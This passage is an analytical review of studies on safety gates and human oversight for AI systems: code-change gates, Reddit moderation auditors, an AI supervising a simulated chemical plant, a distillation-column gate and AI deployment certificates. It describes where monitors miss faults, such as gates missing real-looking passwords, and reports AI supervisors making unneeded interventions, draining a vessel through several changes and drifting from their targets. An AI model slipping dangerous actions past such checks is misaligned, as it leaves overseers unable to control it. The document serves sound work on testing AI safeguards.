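| Situation | Weighted average | Every check must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Password request 85% likely | 0.38, allowed | Blocked |
| Password request certain | 0.45, allowed | Blocked |
| Password detector not responding | Allowed, if the software counts a missing score as zero | Blocked |

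A weighted average can be just as strict. Zabolotnii proves that, for detectors that answer only yes or no, the two methods always agree if the blocking threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which here is 0.25. Any single detector can then block the action, whatever the others report.

Zabolotnii tested both methods on 87 invented file changes that a gate should block or send to a person. The vendor's settings allowed 80 of them. The all-checks gate allowed seven at first and none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors. A well-tuned weighted average gave the same results both times, so the advantage of requiring every check to pass is that there are no weights to set badly, not that it catches more faults.

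The gate also did not repeat its perfect score on 79 new faults, which an AI model from another company wrote without seeing the gate. It allowed 35 of them. Some of these were outside its remit or contained only dummy passwords, but it still missed 16 of the 62 faults it should have caught, such as real-looking passwords inside connection addresses. Somebody other than the builder should write the test cases, because the gate was built to catch the faults its author thought of.

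### Automating only the clearer communities

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), O'Herlihy and Català describe a gate for content moderation at Reddit, where they both work. It would enforce the rules of Reddit and its communities, not the law. One AI model proposes to remove or approve a post, and another AI checks whether the written rules support that decision and whether they could equally support the opposite.

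A community qualifies for automatic moderation if the auditor finds at least 90% of its decisions defensible and at most 15% ambiguous, based on at least 25 decisions. People decide cases in all other communities. On past data, the gate would have automated 78.6% of decisions, of which 2.72% would have been indefensible, instead of 5.66%.

That is a fall of about 52%, yet O'Herlihy and Català report a "risk reduction" of 64.9% without defining it. The results for all the threshold settings they tried fit this formula:

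risk reduction = 1 − (share of communities automated × indefensible rate) / 6.1%

At the chosen thresholds, 77.4% of communities qualify, close to the 78.6% of decisions that the gate automates. The larger reduction therefore seems to be in the number of indefensible automated decisions, which also falls when the gate automates less. By this formula, if the AI decided all of 1,000 cases, about 61 decisions would be indefensible. With the gate, it would decide 786 cases, and about 21 of those decisions would be indefensible. The count falls by 65%, but it leaves out any mistakes people make in the other 214 cases. People probably make some, since the auditor also rejected some decisions on which the AI and human moderators had agreed. The 52% is a better measure of how much safer each automated decision becomes.

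Twenty-five decisions are also too few to judge a community. A community in which one decision in five is indefensible would still have about a 10% chance of meeting the 90% threshold.

The result also depends on which version of the rules the auditor reads. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, three times. The auditor called 18.2% of the decisions ambiguous when given only the rules' headings, which would disqualify the community, but 7.4% when given the full text, which would qualify it. Automating more where the rules are clearer is sensible, but a tester has to record exactly which text the auditor saw.

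The auditor's verdict can also change from run to run. On 44 of 100 disputed cases, it rated the same decision indefensible in at least 100 of 1,000 runs and defensible in at least another 100.

### A safeguard that never fired

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) had an AI supervise a simulated chemical plant during disturbances such as the loss of a raw material. The AI could change targets for pressure, temperature and production, switch on prepared control routines or shut the plant down, but it could not move valves directly.

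Two checks screened each action. One enforced limits on the size and timing of changes. The other simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and vetoed it if it would make an emergency shutdown more likely or leave too little margin.

The main AI model completed all 39 of its 48-hour runs without an emergency shutdown. Alhazmi then removed the simulation check, and later both checks, and the model again completed all 39. In 468 decisions, the simulation check had vetoed nothing, and the other check had rejected only three slightly oversized changes.

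This result does not show whether the checks work. Suppose the AI proposes a disastrous action in a share d of runs, and the checks miss a share m of those actions. The accident rate is then d without the checks and d × m with them. If d is zero in the trial, both rates are zero whatever the value of m, so the trial provides no estimate of m. The true value of d may also be above zero, because 39 clean runs without the checks are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 7%, and these runs covered only 13 different scenarios.

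The failures of other models were more informative. Three of the 156 runs with AI supervision ended in an emergency shutdown, all because of the liquid level in the same vessel. In one, the plant would have recovered without help, but the AI misdiagnosed the problem and made five changes that slowly drained the vessel. Each change was acceptable by itself. The simulation check covered one action at a time and only the next six hours, but the level fell too low about 12 hours after the first change. Alhazmi writes that the checks rejected nothing in these three runs but elsewhere mentions two vetoes in one of them.

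### Provoking the fault

To find out whether a safeguard works, testers have to send it actions it should block. In Alhazmi's plant, they could bypass the AI and submit changes known to cause a shutdown within six hours. If the checks caught all 60 varied examples, the miss rate would probably be below 5%. Testers could then replay the five changes that drained the vessel, to see whether an improved check detects a dangerous sequence.

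Tests should also make the check itself fail. Alhazmi's simulation received the plant's exact state and the current disturbance as inputs. A real plant has only imperfect sensor readings, so the tests should include a stuck sensor. They should also include a simulation that does not finish in time. The AI used the same simulator to plan its actions, so one error in the simulator could make both the plan and the check wrong.

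*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of test, which sits between an AI agent and the software it uses and alters the software's replies. Five agent setups each took 120 tests covering 12 types of fault, and passed between 77 and 105 of them. They passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but fewer than half of those with bad data. Testing these agents only by switching tools off would therefore have greatly overestimated how well they handle faults.

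A gate that blocks often may not be working well. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a gate on an AI that supervised a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, but 534 of these blocks occurred because the column's normal purity target sat exactly on a safety limit, so tiny fluctuations counted as violations. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the normal target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point where the column behaved well, the gate halted all 50 runs at the first decision. Testers therefore need to send the gate harmless proposals as well as dangerous ones.

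Rosenthal's gate limited a real fault: in some runs, the AI gradually accepted the column's drift as its new target. The gate reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77, but Rosenthal concludes that it "contains; it does not recover". The AI's first small changes to the target passed every check, so when the gate blocked a later proposal, it fell back on an accepted target that had already drifted. It also rejected the AI's attempt to return to the correct target. This is a danger of failing stale when nobody has checked that the last version was good.

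The halted runs are also a reason to test restarts. The gate stopped the runs because it had no earlier accepted target to fall back on, and a restart that erased its memory would presumably cause the same problem.

### What a cautious gate costs

Alhazmi's AI models intervened in 40 of 60 runs in which the plant would have stayed within its limits by itself. Alhazmi therefore recommends a gate that blocks any intervention while the plant is forecast to stay safe and on target without it.

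In a small pilot with four scenarios and a different model from the main one, a conservative gate cut the share of time the AI ran the plant without handing control to an operator from 100% to about 41%. At that rate, the AI would be in charge for about 20 hours of a 48-hour run and a person for 28. The pilot was too small to treat 41% as typical, but a plant with a similar split would save little on staff. Its operators would at least stay in practice, which makes the manual fallback more reliable.

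On Reddit, the standard thresholds leave about 23% of communities to human moderators and lower the share of automated decisions that are indefensible by almost three percentage points. Stricter thresholds (95% defensible and 10% ambiguous) leave about 37% of communities to human moderators but lower that share by only another 0.4 points.

The right threshold therefore depends on how many cases moderators can handle. If 1,000 decisions arrive each hour and moderators can handle 250, the standard thresholds would send them 214. If stricter thresholds sent them 350, the backlog would grow by 100 every hour. Tired moderators might then make more mistakes than the stricter thresholds prevent.

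Under Zabolotnii's contract, an action waits or stops when there are too few reviewers. The contract never treats silence as approval, unlike the three-day rule for US gun sales. Failing closed can delay medical care or public services, and Zabolotnii did not measure these delays in real use.

### Fallbacks rehearsed before use

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that residents and officials, as well as operators, should be able to interrupt the systems that run a city's traffic signals, electricity and public buildings. There are three levels:

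| Who decides | Grounds | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| City official | Unfair effects, poor access or poor service beyond agreed limits | 72 hours |
| Civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

When the system is stopped, fallback controls take over. Traffic signals, for example, switch to fixed timings with a walk phase in every cycle. The city must validate each fallback through simulation and drills before it relies on the system. It must also run the system in shadow mode and hold exercises in which operators and community groups practice deciding when to intervene.

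Mushkani's simulations suggest that such fallbacks can be useful. The traffic fallback shortened the median pedestrian's wait from 90 to 56 seconds and added six seconds to the average vehicle's delay. During a power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs went without 14.2 megawatt-hours of electricity under the fallback, compared with 49.7 under the original controller. The total shortage stayed the same, so other customers' losses more than doubled. The size of the improvement also depends on the original controller, which Mushkani had set up in a way that disadvantaged the protected group.

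These results cover only a fallback that is already running. Mushkani did not measure how long it takes to authorize a stop, whether staff switch over correctly or how the system returns to normal. The proposal does not specify what happens if a fault remains when the four hours run out. An automatic restart could repeat the harm, so a drill should let the time limit expire while the fault remains. The drill should then return the signals to automatic control during rush hour, when a mistake would be most visible.

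### When an AI loses its permission

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a gate for whole AI systems. Each system would need a digital certificate for a particular use in a particular place. An assessment would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, the lowest score would have to reach the required threshold, so good auditability could not make up for poor human control.

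Saparning has not tested the scheme, and its risk score needs correcting before anyone does. The paper defines the score as the expected probability and severity of harm but requires a high score for approval, which, taken literally, would favor dangerous systems. Saparning presumably intends higher scores to indicate safer systems, and a standard would have to state this.

Authorities could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, a change in the system or the discovery of false evidence. Other software could check the certificate automatically, which would make revocation a powerful stop control. But Saparning does not explain what would happen to services that depend on the AI, such as a hospital that must keep admitting patients after its triage system loses its certificate overnight.

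Website certificates, which let browsers verify that a site is genuine, have already caused this problem. In July 2024, the certificate company DigiCert discovered that it had not properly checked who controlled some websites, and it planned to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that this could disrupt websites and other services. DigiCert (2024) acknowledged on its status page that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting important services. According to DigiCert's incident timeline (2024), one customer obtained a court order against revocation, and the company extended the deadline to 120 hours.

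An AI certificate could be much harder to replace, because a hospital would need another approved system or enough staff to work without one. Each certificate should therefore specify a fallback and how quickly the AI must stop. If a document is missing, the AI might be allowed to run for 72 hours with a person confirming every decision, but if there is a dangerous fault, it would have to stop immediately.

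The certificate industry has since adopted a rule that could serve as a model. It requires issuers to maintain a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets standards for website certificates, proposed the rule, and Zacharopoulos (2025) reported in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC089* that 29 of the 30 issuers that voted supported it.

Testing such a plan on live services is controversial. In *MRSP 3.0*, a mailing-list discussion about similar rules for Mozilla's browser, one issuer objected that its contracts did not cover revoking customers' working certificates just for a test. For AI, a regulator could revoke the certificate of a copy running in shadow mode while the hospital practiced its fallback. This would show whether the revocation reached the software and whether staff could cope, without withdrawing a service patients needed.

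### What simulation leaves untested

None of these experiments used real reviewers. In Zabolotnii's final test, the reviewers' answers were scripted, and none of the 72 attempted actions required the gate to wait for an unavailable reviewer. Utah's staged trials of AI prescribing are beginning to provide evidence of how often real reviewers disagree with an AI, but there is no such evidence for prototypes with other uses.

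The experiments also did not include real backlogs or the delay while a person takes over from the AI. None stopped a gate for several hours, let cases accumulate and then restarted it.

The AI models will also change. In Alhazmi's study, the checks rejected three proposals from the main model and 27 from another. Rosenthal found that one extra line of instructions stopped the AI from accepting the column's drift, which it had done in six of ten runs. A small update could just as easily introduce a new fault. Settings can also differ from what a tester intended. Rosenthal asked for a model with its step-by-step reasoning mode off, but the company hosting it left the mode on. Builders should therefore rerun the same set of planted faults after every change to the model, its instructions or its host.

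*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, also requires every safety check to pass. The paper calls for plant profiles written by independent authors, a broader range of cases and separate safety assurance at each site before anyone can claim the framework is ready for deployment. Zabolotnii outlines a suitable field study, in which two qualified reviewers would first label real tasks. Researchers would then plant one fault in a copy of each task and compare the gate with a simpler one that has the same detectors. They would count harmful actions, wrongful refusals, completed reviews and delays. The study could also include a six-hour outage and a change of model halfway through, to test whether the gate and its reviewers recover.
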